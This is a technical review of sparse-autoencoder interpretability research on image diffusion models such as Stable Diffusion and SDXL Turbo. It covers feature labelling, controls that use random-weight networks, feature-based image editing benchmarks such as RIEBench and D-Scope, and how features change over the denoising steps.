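The detector can only name things that have outlines, which excludes much of what the dictionaries seem to contain. A feature for fur texture, which covers part of an animal, would get the animal's name or none. A relation such as "inside" has no outline. A style feature that is active over the whole picture overlaps with anything that fills the frame, such as a wall or the sky. Tinaz and colleagues also had to look at the strongest examples themselves to find their features for cartoons and paintings.

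Other features in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are active only in a certain corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows. If one of these covers the bottom of the image, the detector might well label it "floor" or "grass". Tinaz and colleagues suspect that such features result from the training rule, which encourages the SAE to use k features even where it can't find k meaningful ones. The features may serve only to reduce the remaining error. If so, they have no visual meaning, but neither labelling method is likely to identify them as meaningless.

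GPT-4o can in principle name textures, styles and positions, and its instructions mentioned that a feature could be "a place on an image", but it often fails when the examples have little else in common. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) shows that such features are hard even for people to recognise. The paper studies a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, using an SAE that Cywiński and Deja had trained. The images that activate feature 9984 share no object or texture, but all have a composition that runs diagonally from top left to bottom right.

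To see what a feature responds to, Szokalski and Modrzejewski created a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. They started from an image made by steering with the feature, then adjusted its latent 100 times in whichever direction raised the feature's activation. For feature 9984, this produced coloured strokes along the same diagonal, from different starting noise and at different noise levels. Feature 10331 produced human figures. When they applied the method to single channels of the layer without the SAE, the results were mostly muddled, such as a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers for one channel.

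The method pushes features far beyond their normal range, so the optimised pictures may exaggerate or distort what a feature represents. The activation of feature 9984, for example, reached 10.6, compared with 3 to 4 in ordinary use. This is less of a concern for the two features above, because their optimised pictures match the ordinary examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the method by eye on 30 features and 30 channels. They also judged the results by eye, because there is no accepted metric for human interpretability. Steering with the same features produced mostly uniform grey pictures, so here too, steering had no clear effect even though the features had clear examples.

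### Would an untrained network score as well?

If an SAE finds interpretable features in an untrained network, those features can't reflect anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this happens with the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

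For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were those on which the feature was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the explanations for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. Explanations can fail this test, since scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred.

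A likely reason is that the input already has a sparse structure. Suppose an input vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random layer W turns x into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can still recover z. Its features then reflect structure in the text, not anything the network has learned.

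Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words activate each feature, and they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real in trained models. In trained models, features in deeper layers respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still respond to only one word or a few. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess-playing networks also found clear gaps between trained and random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports finding no coherent features in three untrained language models, but it examined the networks' own dimensions and did not use an SAE.

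*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, the feature directions kept their random starting values throughout training. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. So a good causality score isn't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features either.

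Another test used artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. TopK, the kind that most studies of image generators use, recovered 43% but still missed most of the rarer directions.

Nobody seems to have published a control for an image generator that uses a network with random weights. In the closest result, Cywiński and Deja identified the object in a picture by comparing it with pictures that had similar SAE feature activations. Even randomly chosen features did much better than guessing. This shows that information about objects is spread widely through the dictionary, but features from a random network might also do better than guessing, because the prompt names the object and every block receives the prompt.

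The same reasoning suggests that specificity scores need the control more than activation maps do. If the text encoder stayed intact and only the U-Net's weights were random, some features would probably still be active for all prompts about kitchens. These features could get a good specificity score because the trained model's pictures for those prompts would resemble one another. For activation maps, a random network would have less to work with. In a one-step generator, the network receives only a prompt and pure noise, neither of which contains the outline of a sloth, so a random network would have little basis for making a fur feature active exactly where the fur later appears.

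*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes SAEs trained on the activations of CLIP's image encoder as it processed 1.3 million samples of pure noise. Many of their features still responded consistently to recognisable things in real photographs. That structure must have come from the trained network, not the noise. This makes it more plausible that features from one-step generators, whose image input is also pure noise, reflect something the generator has learned.

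A direct test would take fairly little compute, since Tinaz and colleagues trained an SAE for one block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about an hour on a single graphics card. The main difficulty is that a generator with random weights produces no usable pictures, so researchers would have to compare its features with the pictures that the trained generator makes from the same prompts and starting noise.

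## Can features steer or edit an image as it is generated?

Adding a feature's direction during generation often changes the image as you would expect from the feature's label. It is less clear that SAEs are the best tool for this. The main alternative is a dense direction, which is the difference between the activations of two images (one with a pig and one with a rabbit, say) and doesn't require an SAE. In one benchmark, sets of features beat dense directions in eight of nine kinds of edit. In another, single features achieved at most 86% of a dense direction's effect.

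### Three ways to intervene

Surkov and colleagues use three interventions. In the formulas below, u is a block's update at one grid position, f is a feature's direction, and s is the feature's activation at that position.

| Intervention | New update | Setting the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Painting | u + α · m · f | Strength α and a mask m, which is 1 inside the painted area and 0 outside |
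| Scaling | u + β · s · f | Factor β |
| Feature alone, empty prompt | γ · k · μ · f | Factor γ, usually 1 |

The sloth pictures described earlier used scaling and the empty prompt, and μ and k mean the same here. Painting is the most useful of the three for editing because it can add a feature where the generator did not put it.

Suppose a feature for tiger stripes has an activation of 4 on a tiger and 0 on a cat beside it. Scaling with β = 1 adds 4f to the tiger, but no value of β changes the cat. Painting both animals with α = 3 adds 3f to each, so the cat can get stripes. Scaling is more precise for removing stripes, because β = −1 subtracts exactly the amount that the SAE detected. Painting both animals with α = −4 would also push the cat to −4, which may not mean "no stripes".

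Surkov and colleagues built an app in which a user generates a picture, picks a feature as a brush and paints over part of the image. The generator then remakes the picture from the same prompt with the feature added in the painted area. Their examples include adding stripes to a pirate's face, changing the shape of an ear and subtracting a beard feature from the pirate's chin. Users can make several edits to the same picture. Painting the whole image works for down.2.1 features such as "cartoon" or "evil", but works poorly for up.0.1 features, which mostly act locally.

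The right strength depends on the picture. The ear feature, 1941 in up.0.0, needed a strength of 5 on the pirate and 3 on a cat. In the version of the app for ordinary SDXL, Surkov and colleagues warn that some brushes don't mix well with some images. The app also shows each feature's empty-prompt image as an icon, which works best for down.2.1 and up.0.1. The icon previews what the feature does, while the examples that activate it most strongly show only when it is active.

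### Why guidance can hide an edit

SDXL Turbo needs no guidance, so each denoising step has only one pass to edit. Ordinary SDXL uses two passes per step for guidance, so anyone steering it has to decide which to change. Changing both in the same way works badly.

The guidance formula given earlier shows why. With the guidance scale now written as w (because s stands for an activation here), it can be rearranged as

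guided prediction = w · (prompted prediction) + (1 − w) · (unprompted prediction)

If an edit changes the prompted prediction by d₁ and the unprompted one by d₂, the guided prediction changes by

w · d₁ + (1 − w) · d₂

When w is above 1, the two factors have opposite signs. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes the same point about steering vectors in Stable Diffusion 3.5. It uses a separate vector for each pass because a shared vector can't control the two changes independently.

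If the network responds linearly, adding the feature changes either prediction by the same amount d, and subtracting it changes either by −d. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026), for example, used w = 7.5 when steering Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Edit | Change in the guided prediction | At w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add to both passes | d | 1 × d |
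| Add to the prompted pass only | wd | 7.5 × d |
| Add to the prompted pass, subtract from the unprompted pass | (2w − 1)d | 14 × d |
| Add to the unprompted pass only | (1 − w)d | −6.5 × d |

Guidance does not amplify a feature added to both passes, but it multiplies everything that comes from the prompt by 7.5, so the edit is easily lost. Subtracting the feature from the unprompted pass (last row) helps because guidance pushes the image away from whatever the unprompted prediction contains.

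The "tiger texture" feature (4977 in up.0.1) behaves much as the calculation predicts. When Surkov and colleagues added it to both passes of SDXL, no stripes appeared, even at twice the strength they used for the other edits, which at w = 7.5 would be an effect of 2d. Adding it to only the prompted pass (7.5d) produced stripes, and adding it to one pass while subtracting it from the other (14d) worked best.

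The calculation is only approximate because a real network is not linear. A direction may well do more in the prompted pass, where the prompt supplies a suitable context, than in the unprompted one. The effects also build up over the steps, since a latent that has acquired faint stripes goes into both passes of the next step. If the approximation is good enough, the opposite-sign edit should look much like an edit of the prompted pass alone at about 1.9 times the strength (14/7.5). If a test confirms this, subtracting from the unprompted pass only makes the edit stronger. Yeung and colleagues leave the unprompted pass unchanged, so their strengths are not comparable with those of Surkov and colleagues in SDXL.

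### How RIEBench moves features between images

Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench ("representation-based image editing benchmark") to measure how often edits work on SDXL Turbo, running in four steps, and what else they change, since example pictures can show only that an edit is possible.

The prompts come from PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images that *Direct Inversion* (2023) introduced to test software that edits existing images. Each image has a prompt describing it and a second prompt describing the desired result. Surkov and colleagues took the first 50 examples from each of PIE-Bench's ten edit types except "random". For each example, they generated one image from each prompt, using the same starting noise for both. They then checked the results by hand and kept the 296 examples in which both images matched their prompts and an automatic program, Grounded SAM2, had outlined exactly the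 relevant parts.

| Type of edit | Examples | One of the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Change an object | 36 | A cute bunny becomes a pig |
| Add an object | 27 | A woman's black hair gets flowers |
| Delete an object | 43 | A lion at a table loses its laptop |
| Change content | 21 | A calm woman laughs |
| Change pose | 20 | A dog lying down jumps up |
| Change colour | 30 | A black raven turns white |
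| Change material | 26 | A young man becomes a robot |
| Change background | 46 | Woods at night become a city |
| Change style | 47 | A photographed clown becomes pixel art |

For the bunny, call the image made from the original prompt the recipient and the pig image the donor. The test then works as follows:

1. Generate both images from the same noise and record the feature activations in the four main transformer blocks.
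2. Outline the pig in one image and the bunny in the other.
3. Average each feature's activation inside each outline, over positions and denoising steps.
4. Rank all the features of the four blocks by how much more prominent they are in the pig than in the bunny.
5. Generate the bunny image again from its own prompt, while adding the features at the top of the ranking and subtracting those at the bottom.

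The score for the ranking in step 4 is

donor activation / sum of all donor activations − recipient activation / sum of all recipient activations

where each activation is the average from step 3. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose the averages add up to 30 in the pig and 40 in the bunny.

| Feature (invented label) | Share in the pig | Share in the bunny | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 3/30 = 0.10 | 0/40 = 0 | 0.10 |
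| Short fur | 6/30 = 0.20 | 8/40 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Long ears | 0/30 = 0 | 4/40 = 0.10 | −0.10 |

The procedure adds the snout, subtracts the long ears and leaves the fur unchanged. Without the division, fur would seem to belong more to the bunny only because the activations in that image are larger overall.

In the bunny example, the added features keep the positions they had in the pig image, so the snout goes where the pig's snout was. Other edits work differently. To delete a laptop, the procedure compares features inside the laptop's outline with those in the rest of the same picture, then subtracts the laptop's features and adds background features in their place. To change the style, it uses the whole grid and gives each feature the same value at every position. For changes of colour, material and background, the appendix's picture captions describe spreading each feature's average over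 the recipient's outline, but its written instructions describe keeping the donor's positions.

Surkov and colleagues ran the same transfers with two alternatives to SAE features. One uses single neurons from the feed-forward layers. Each block has 51,200 of these neurons, ten times the number of SAE features. The other is dense steering, which adds the donor's entire block update inside the donor's outline and subtracts the recipient's entire update inside the recipient's outline. Dense steering has no features to choose, so only its strength can vary.

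### Eight wins out of nine, with a strong rival

RIEBench gives every edited image two scores. CLIP similarity to the edited prompt measures how well the image now shows a pig, and LPIPS distance from the original measures how much the image has changed overall. Both are needed because leaving the bunny image unchanged gives a perfect LPIPS of zero, while replacing it entirely with the pig image gives a high CLIP similarity. The researchers varied the number of features and the strength, and plotted CLIP similarity against LPIPS. A better method reaches a higher similarity for the same amount of change.

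By that standard, SAE features beat both neurons and dense steering in eight of the nine types of edit. The exception was deleting objects, where a common failure is that the object reappears elsewhere in the image, as the lion's laptop does. This can happen because the prompt still includes a laptop and the edit affects only one area, so the generator can draw the laptop at the other end of the table.

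The comparison with neurons is somewhat uneven, because a block's update includes what its attention layers add, while the neurons belong only to its feed-forward layers. Moving neurons therefore can't transfer everything that moving SAE features can. Still, the demonstration on EPFL's project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, transfers far more neurons than features. Its sliders set how many are transferred, from 1 to 64 for SAE features and from 1,000 to 64,000 for neurons.

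Dense steering is the more serious rival, and Surkov and colleagues themselves call it "highly effective". They also found that SAE edits at strength 1 approach dense steering as the number of transferred features grows. The decoder's formula explains this. The sum of all active features, each multiplied by its activation, equals the SAE's reconstruction of the update minus a constant. Where the two outlines overlap, adding all the donor's features and subtracting all the recipient's therefore changes the update by

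reconstructed donor update − reconstructed recipient update

Dense steering computes the same difference from the real updates instead of the reconstructions, so the two edits differ only by the SAE's reconstruction error.

So the dictionary's advantage must come from moving only some of the features. If the pig and the bunny also differ in lighting and focus, dense steering at a low strength transfers a little of every difference, including the snout and the lighting. An SAE edit can transfer the snout at full strength and leave the lighting unchanged, which raises CLIP similarity with a smaller increase in LPIPS.

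Yeung and colleagues reused all 296 pairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found no clear advantage for dictionaries. They measured the gain in CLIP similarity to the edited prompt at two fixed amounts of image change, LPIPS 0.15 and 0.25. Their SAE, trained on whole denoising runs, gained 0.18 at the first and 0.34 at the second. Steering without a dictionary gained 0.14 and 0.32, and a dictionary trained on one step and reused at all others gained 0.14 and 0.25. The 95% intervals are wide (at LPIPS 0.15, 0.06 to 0.30 for their SAE and 0.02 to 0.26 for steering without a dictionary), so this test can't separate the methods.

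This is compatible with the SDXL Turbo result, because Yeung and colleagues transferred the full difference between the donor's and recipient's feature activations, and an SAE edit that includes every feature should resemble a dense one. They also steered only at the bottleneck of the U-Net, whereas most of the features chosen for RIEBench on SDXL Turbo came from the two blocks on the enlarging side. Their result does suggest that a dictionary brings little benefit unless one uses it to select particular features.

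RIEBench is also limited in practice because it selects features from a second image that already shows the desired result. This is fine for testing whether features carry the right content, but someone who wants to edit a picture usually has only a description of the change.

### Finding a feature from a few words

D-Scope, which Xu and colleagues built for diffusion transformers, edits an image from a text description. When a user types "red dress", the system picks one feature from a dictionary of 18,432, and the generator regenerates the picture with that feature's direction added to the dress. Nobody has to label the features beforehand.

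A feature's direction is a list of 1,152 numbers inside the generator, and there is no obvious way to compare it with a phrase. Xu and colleagues therefore use images to link the two. They run each feature's 64 image patches, described earlier, through SigLIP 2, a model that, like CLIP, turns images and texts into comparable vectors. They average the 64 vectors, giving more weight to patches where the feature is more active, and scale the result to length one. The resulting vector, v, represents what the feature responds to. They do this only for features that are active in at least 64 of 10,000 generated images.

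In direct retrieval, SigLIP 2 turns the user's words into a vector t, and the system picks the feature whose vector v has the largest dot product with t. This can fail for a phrase like "red dress", which describes an object as well as a colour. The best match may be a feature for dresses of any colour, and adding that feature to an image of a green dress won't make the dress red.

Contrastive retrieval subtracts a reference phrase before searching:

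t("red dress") − t("dress"), scaled to length one

Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" should leave a vector that mostly represents redness. In an invented two-dimensional example, the first number stands for "dress" and the second for "red". If "dress" is at (1, 0) and "red dress" is at (0.8, 0.6), the difference is (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling to length 1.

| Feature | v | Direct match | Contrastive match |
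|---|---|---|---|
| Any dress | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.32 |
| Anything red | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Direct retrieval picks the dress feature, while contrastive retrieval picks the red one. In one of the real dictionaries, the subtraction similarly ruled out feature 14976, which responded mainly to the object. If the prompt already includes a colour, so does the reference phrase. For a green dress, the system subtracts "green dress", so the difference points from green towards red.

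The edit itself is a form of painting. An automatic program, SAM 3, outlines the dress in the unedited image, and the system changes the residual stream at every position inside the outline:

h′ = h + ρ · R · f

Here f has length one, and R is the typical length of the residual vector at that layer and denoising step, measured on 200 unedited images. At a strength of ρ = 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as a typical residual vector. This makes strengths easier to compare between generators than the raw values of α in SDXL Turbo. The prompt and starting noise stay the same, and the system adds the same direction at every denoising step.

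### One thousand edits with one feature each

Xu and colleagues wrote 1,000 cases to test the system, with ten prompts for each of 100 target concepts. The concepts are split evenly among five categories: colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (straight hair to curly), and local state or geometry (a closed umbrella to an open one). For each concept, five prompts don't specify the attribute and five state its opposite. When the target is a rose in full bloom, for example, one prompt describes a rose in a garden and another describes a closed rose bud in a garden.

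They ran the cases on three generators, always at layer 14. Two were SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, the few-step transformers on which they had trained their dictionaries. The third was SANA, SANA-Sprint's many-step teacher, which they steered with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries. They had 15 dictionaries to choose from for each generator.

An edit's gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the query and a crop around the target region, and its disturbance is the LPIPS change outside that region. Two reference methods use a full prompt for the edited scene, which D-Scope doesn't have. The first generates a new image from that prompt. The second also generates the new image, then averages the activations over the target region in the new and old images. It uses the difference between the two averages as a dense direction, which it adds in the same way as a feature. Each table cell gives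 the gain and then the disturbance, both multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New image from the edited prompt | 37.9 / 393 | 36.4 / 290 | 39.3 / 421 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 / 147 | 29.0 / 60 | 34.8 / 219 |
| One feature, best dictionary | 33.4 / 166 | 22.6 / 54 | 30.0 / 242 |

The single features in the last row, all found by contrastive retrieval, reached 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense direction's gain. This is a good result for a method that chooses features from words alone. The dense direction is tailored to each picture, while a feature's direction for a given colour or material is the same in every picture.

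The dense direction also disturbed the rest of the image less in two of the three generators. On SANA-Sprint its disturbance was 147, compared with 153 to 176 for the 15 dictionaries with contrastive retrieval. On SANA every dictionary also caused more disturbance than the dense direction. On Nitro-1-PixArt every dictionary caused less, but the edits were also weaker, which may fully explain the difference. These results don't support the idea that sparse features, because each represents one thing, make cleaner edits than dense directions.

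Contrastive retrieval gave a higher average gain than direct retrieval in all 45 comparisons (15 dictionaries on each of three generators). The average rose from 21.8 to 30.6 on SANA-Sprint and from 19.8 to 28.4 on SANA, but only from 17.9 to 19.9 on Nitro-1-PixArt. Contrastive retrieval disturbed the surroundings less than direct retrieval for 14 of the 15 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt, but more for all 15 on SANA.

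Colours and textures were easier to change than states and shapes, as one would expect when an edit adds a single direction evenly over a region. Making a dress red requires roughly the same change everywhere on the dress, but opening an umbrella requires different changes at the handle, the ribs and the edge of the cloth, some of them outside the outline of the closed umbrella. RIEBench avoids part of this problem by moving many features and, for most types of edit, keeping each feature's map of positions.

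### How the choice of strength affects the scores

For features and dense directions, Xu and colleagues generated an image at each of ten strengths from ρ = 0.05 to ρ = 1.5 in every case and kept the one with the highest gain. This resembles how a person would use a slider, but it gives higher scores than a fixed strength would.

Part of the increase is luck, because it comes from picking the best of ten images. If a direction had no useful effect and its ten scores varied randomly and independently around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the best score would still average about 7.7. The real effect of luck is probably smaller, since neighbouring strengths give similar images, but a positive gain alone is weak evidence that a feature works. Applying the same selection to a random direction would show how much of the gain is luck, but the benchmark's published results don't include this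 comparison.

The selection also explains why the table shows a slightly higher gain on SANA-Sprint for the dense direction than for a new image made from the edited prompt, even though the direction was derived from that image. There are ten attempts with the dense direction and only one with the new image.

Luck distorts the percentages less than the raw gains because features and dense directions both had ten attempts. If 5 points of every gain were luck, the ratio would fall only from 86% to 84% on SANA-Sprint, though from 78% to 73% on Nitro-1-PixArt. The three percentages also come from the best dictionary for each generator, which matters more. The averages over all 15 dictionaries are 79%, 69% and 82%.

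Choosing by gain alone makes the disturbance figures worse than they need to be. With one feature for "red dress", raising ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 did not improve the match but nearly doubled the change outside the dress. The rule uses disturbance only to break ties, so it will select a much rougher edit for a tiny increase in gain. A user who watched the whole picture would often stop raising ρ sooner. RIEBench handles this better because its curves show the gain at every level of change.

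The scores may also be biased, because SigLIP 2 is used to find the feature, choose its strength and score the result. If SigLIP 2 scores a certain kind of red fabric too highly, D-Scope will tend to retrieve a feature for that fabric and then receive a high score for producing it. SigLIP 2 isn't used to choose the dense direction, so this bias would favour the features. Scoring the same images with a different model, or with human judges, would show how large the bias is.

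### A feature that detects a thing need not produce it

RIEBench and D-Scope both choose features by when they are active, then use them for their effect on the image. When a feature is active depends on the SAE's encoder, but its effect depends on the decoder. Training links the encoder and decoder only through the reconstruction of activations, and includes no test of how a feature's direction changes the finished image.

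Suppose a feature is active on every dog, but later layers use it only to put a shadow on the ground. It would look like a dog feature in example patches, but adding it to an empty lawn might produce a shadow without a dog. The mid.0 features in SDXL Turbo, whose edits barely change the picture, may be a real case of this.

Research on language models supports the distinction. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature two scores, based on the words associated with it. The input score measures how well those words fit the feature's activations, and the output score measures how well they fit its effect on the generated text. In the Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered much better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*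 (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics does not give the best steering. RIEBench's ranking uses a statistic of this type.

Xu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their uneven results on disturbance. Their search uses the patches that activate a feature, but how far an edit spreads depends on what the feature's direction adds to the residual stream. Better retrieval can therefore find a more relevant feature without limiting the spread of the edit.

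Dense directions avoid part of this problem because they come from the difference between images with and without the desired property, although that difference can also include things that accompany the property. A dense direction also doesn't always require a new target image for every edit. *SHIFT* (2026) builds one from a small set of paired prompts, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style", by averaging the differences in activations at the text tokens of a diffusion transformer. It computes the direction at the first denoising step and reuses it at all the others. This makes it a closer competitor to a fixed SAE feature than D-Scope's direction, which is made for each edit, but neither RIEBench nor D-Scope includes a reusable dense direction of this kind. An SAE still has the advantage of supplying thousands of directions from one training run.

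One improvement would be to search for features by their effect. A system could compare the user's words with the empty-prompt images, which show what each feature produces by itself, instead of with the patches that activate the feature. A dictionary of 5,120 features would need 5,120 one-step images, far fewer than the 1.5 million used to train the dictionary. This search should work best for down.2.1 and up.0.1. Features in up.0.0 need a suitable context, so the system would have to test each one in images that already provide that context.

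## How do features change over the denoising steps?

An ordinary diffusion model takes dozens of denoising steps to make a picture. A feature's direction can stay the same across these steps while its effect on the picture changes, so two SAE findings that seem to disagree can both hold. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the start, middle and end of the run, and found that edits could move objects at the start and change the style in the middle, but did very little at the end. Surkov and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on one-step images also describe every step of a longer run well.

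### Separate dictionaries for three moments

Tinaz and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps, with time t going from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished image). At t = 1, 0.5 and 0, they stored the updates of the three blocks described earlier (the bottleneck and its two neighbours) in both guidance passes, prompted and unprompted, which gave 18 sets of activations. They trained two SAEs on each set, one with k = 10 and one with k = 20, each with 5,120 features. The table shows explained variance at k = 10, with the prompted pass first.

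| Block | Start (t = 1) | Middle (t = 0.5) | End (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking side | 51.7% / 58.6% | 37.6% / 36.9% | 36.6% / 36.4% |
| Bottleneck | 56.4% / 65.7% | 50.9% / 50.8% | 50.5% / 50.7% |
| Enlarging side | 57.7% / 71.4% | 45.3% / 45.3% | 44.0% / 44.0% |

The first step is the easiest to reconstruct in every block. The difference between it and later steps is largest in the unprompted pass, probably because every image there has the same empty prompt and the network's only other input is noise. Reconstruction scores hardly change between the middle and the end. Yeung and colleagues saw a similar division at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the activations of the first 10 to 15 of 50 steps form a separate phase and the later ones differ mainly in scale.

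The word lists that serve as the features' labels also become more specific and overlap less. The average similarity between a word and the centre of its list rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.64 in the middle and 0.66 at the last step, while the similarity between different lists fell from 0.43 to 0.36 and then 0.34. The vaguer, more overlapping labels of the early features matter for the editing experiments below.

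### Predicting the layout before there is a picture

The labels make it possible to guess the layout of the finished image from the features at any of the three moments. For the noun "church" in a prompt, the method works like this:

1. At each position of the grid, find the most active features.
2. Look up their words in the concept dictionary and combine the words' Word2Vec vectors into one vector for that position.
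3. Compare this vector with the Word2Vec vector for "church".
4. Mark every position where the similarity is above a fixed threshold. The marked positions are the predicted outline of the church.

The bottleneck's IoU of about 0.26 during the first step, mentioned earlier, is modest. If two regions are the same size, the overlap covers about 41% of each, so the method finds the rough location but little of the shape. The bottleneck lies halfway through the network, so this information is present before the network has finished its first pass.

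For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", the features at that point already indicate where the men and the trees will be, while the model's estimate of the clean image is still an unrecognisable blur. The estimate is blurry because the model is trained to minimise average squared error. Many pictures are compatible with the same nearly pure noise, and the prediction with the lowest average error is a blend of them all.

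Different starting noise gives different images for the same prompt, so the final layout must depend on the noise. Tinaz and colleagues could also predict a rough layout from the unprompted pass at the first step, though less accurately. In that pass the network gets no description of the scene, so any information specific to the image must come from the noise.

It is less clear how much of the 0.26 is specific to the image. Skies are usually at the top of a picture, grass at the bottom, and the main object is often in the centre. A predictor that always predicted these positions would score above zero without using the noise at all, and the published results don't include such a baseline.

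Accuracy rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off, which suggests that the layout is mostly settled by then. Part of the levelling may come from the automatic reference outlines, since Tinaz and colleagues found that the outlines predicted from late features were often better than the references. The late features were also more specific. In one picture of a church, the outline predicted at the end left out the doors and windows, apparently because those positions now had their own features.

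### Moving a dog into a corner

Tinaz and colleagues edited the features at the bottleneck to test whether they control the layout, which prediction alone can't show. They divided the run into an early stage (t from 1 to 0.6), a middle stage (0.6 to 0.2) and a final stage (0.2 to 0). These stages have about 20, 20 and 10 steps if the steps are evenly spaced.

The first task was to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture. The researchers collected every feature whose dictionary entry contained the object's name, added those features inside the chosen quarter and subtracted them everywhere else. They scaled the added amount at each position to the overall strength of the SAE's activations there.

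In the early stage, the edit moved the objects to the chosen quarter of the image and kept other things in the scene, such as a flower. In the middle stage, the objects stayed where they were and the edit caused visible distortions. In one example, an edit meant to move a large book to the top left turned a tea cup in that corner into a second book. In the final stage, only small details changed.

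For a larger test they used ten objects and all four quarters of the image. A segmentation program, CLIPSeg, located the object in each finished image, and an edit counted as successful if the object's centre was in the intended quarter. The second task was to change the style or setting of the whole image by adding one feature at every position. They did this for 1,000 prompts with three features, one each for cartoons, paintings, and scenes with sea and sand. An edit counted as successful if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to the words in the feature's dictionary entry by any amount.

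| Stage | Object in the right quarter | Successful whole-image edits | Average rise in CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An edit that did nothing would score 25% on the first task, because every unedited object has its centre in exactly one of the four quarters. The middle stage scores slightly higher, at 35%, perhaps because in cases like the tea cup a new object pulls the measured centre towards the target.

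In the second task's example images, adding the cartoon feature early changed the composition a lot but did not turn the picture into a cartoon. When the researchers added it in the middle stage, the composition stayed the same and the picture looked more like a cartoon as they raised the strength. In the final stage, even strong edits changed only fine texture.

The success rates of 69% and 78% for whole-image edits are weak, because edits that changed the similarity at random would succeed about half the time. The target words also come from an object detector, which is not well suited to naming a style. The final stage performs less poorly relative to how little it changes the image. It gained 0.006 for an LPIPS of 0.114, which is about the same ratio as in the middle stage (0.021 for 0.385). The early stage gained only 0.007 for a far larger change.

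### What could make the stages look more different than they are

The strength of the edits varied by stage. For moving objects, the published settings are 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the failed middle-stage edits used a tenth of the early setting. A stronger edit might not have helped, since the pictures were already distorted and the final stage did worse than the middle despite a higher setting. Tinaz and colleagues expect that tuning would improve the scores.

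Their main caveat, mentioned earlier, is that skip connections and the unprompted pass may let information bypass an edit at the bottleneck. This also limits what can be concluded from the late failures. By the middle of the run, the noisy latent already contains the outline of the dog, and the skip connections carry that outline to the enlarging side of the network. The experiment shows that editing the bottleneck can no longer move the dog, but editing several blocks at once might.

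They suggest repeating the work on diffusion transformers, which lack these skip connections, and expect similar results because the training objective is the same. The leak through the skip connections would disappear, but an outline already in the latent would still enter the network at every step and interfere with the edit.

The separate dictionaries also make it hard to follow a feature over time, because a feature in one dictionary has no defined counterpart in the next. The researchers therefore chose their three features at t = 0.5 and looked for the features with the most similar labels at the other two moments. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* that this design does not enforce consistent concepts over time. Since the labels are vaguest at the start, an early edit for "painting"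 may have failed partly because it used the wrong feature.

### One-step dictionaries in longer runs

Using the same dictionary at every step avoids the matching problem, provided the dictionary still fits. Surkov and colleagues tested this with their k = 160 dictionaries, which they had trained only on one-step images from SDXL Turbo. They applied the dictionaries to 100 random images generated by SDXL Turbo in four steps and by ordinary SDXL in 20 steps. SDXL Turbo was distilled from SDXL, whose normal image size gives the blocks they studied four times as many positions. Explained variance stayed high throughout both kinds of run, without further training.

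They also compared each step's feature activations with the previous step's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The features settled quickly, and then consecutive steps had very similar activations for most of the run.

These results are good evidence that the one-step directions remain useful, but the features could still change a lot. With k = 160, the dictionary can approximate an unfamiliar vector in many ways. The k = 10 dictionaries of Tinaz and colleagues explained less of the later steps even though they were trained on those steps. Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the strongest activations and is unaffected by their overall size, so it would still be 1 if every activation fell by half from one step to the next.

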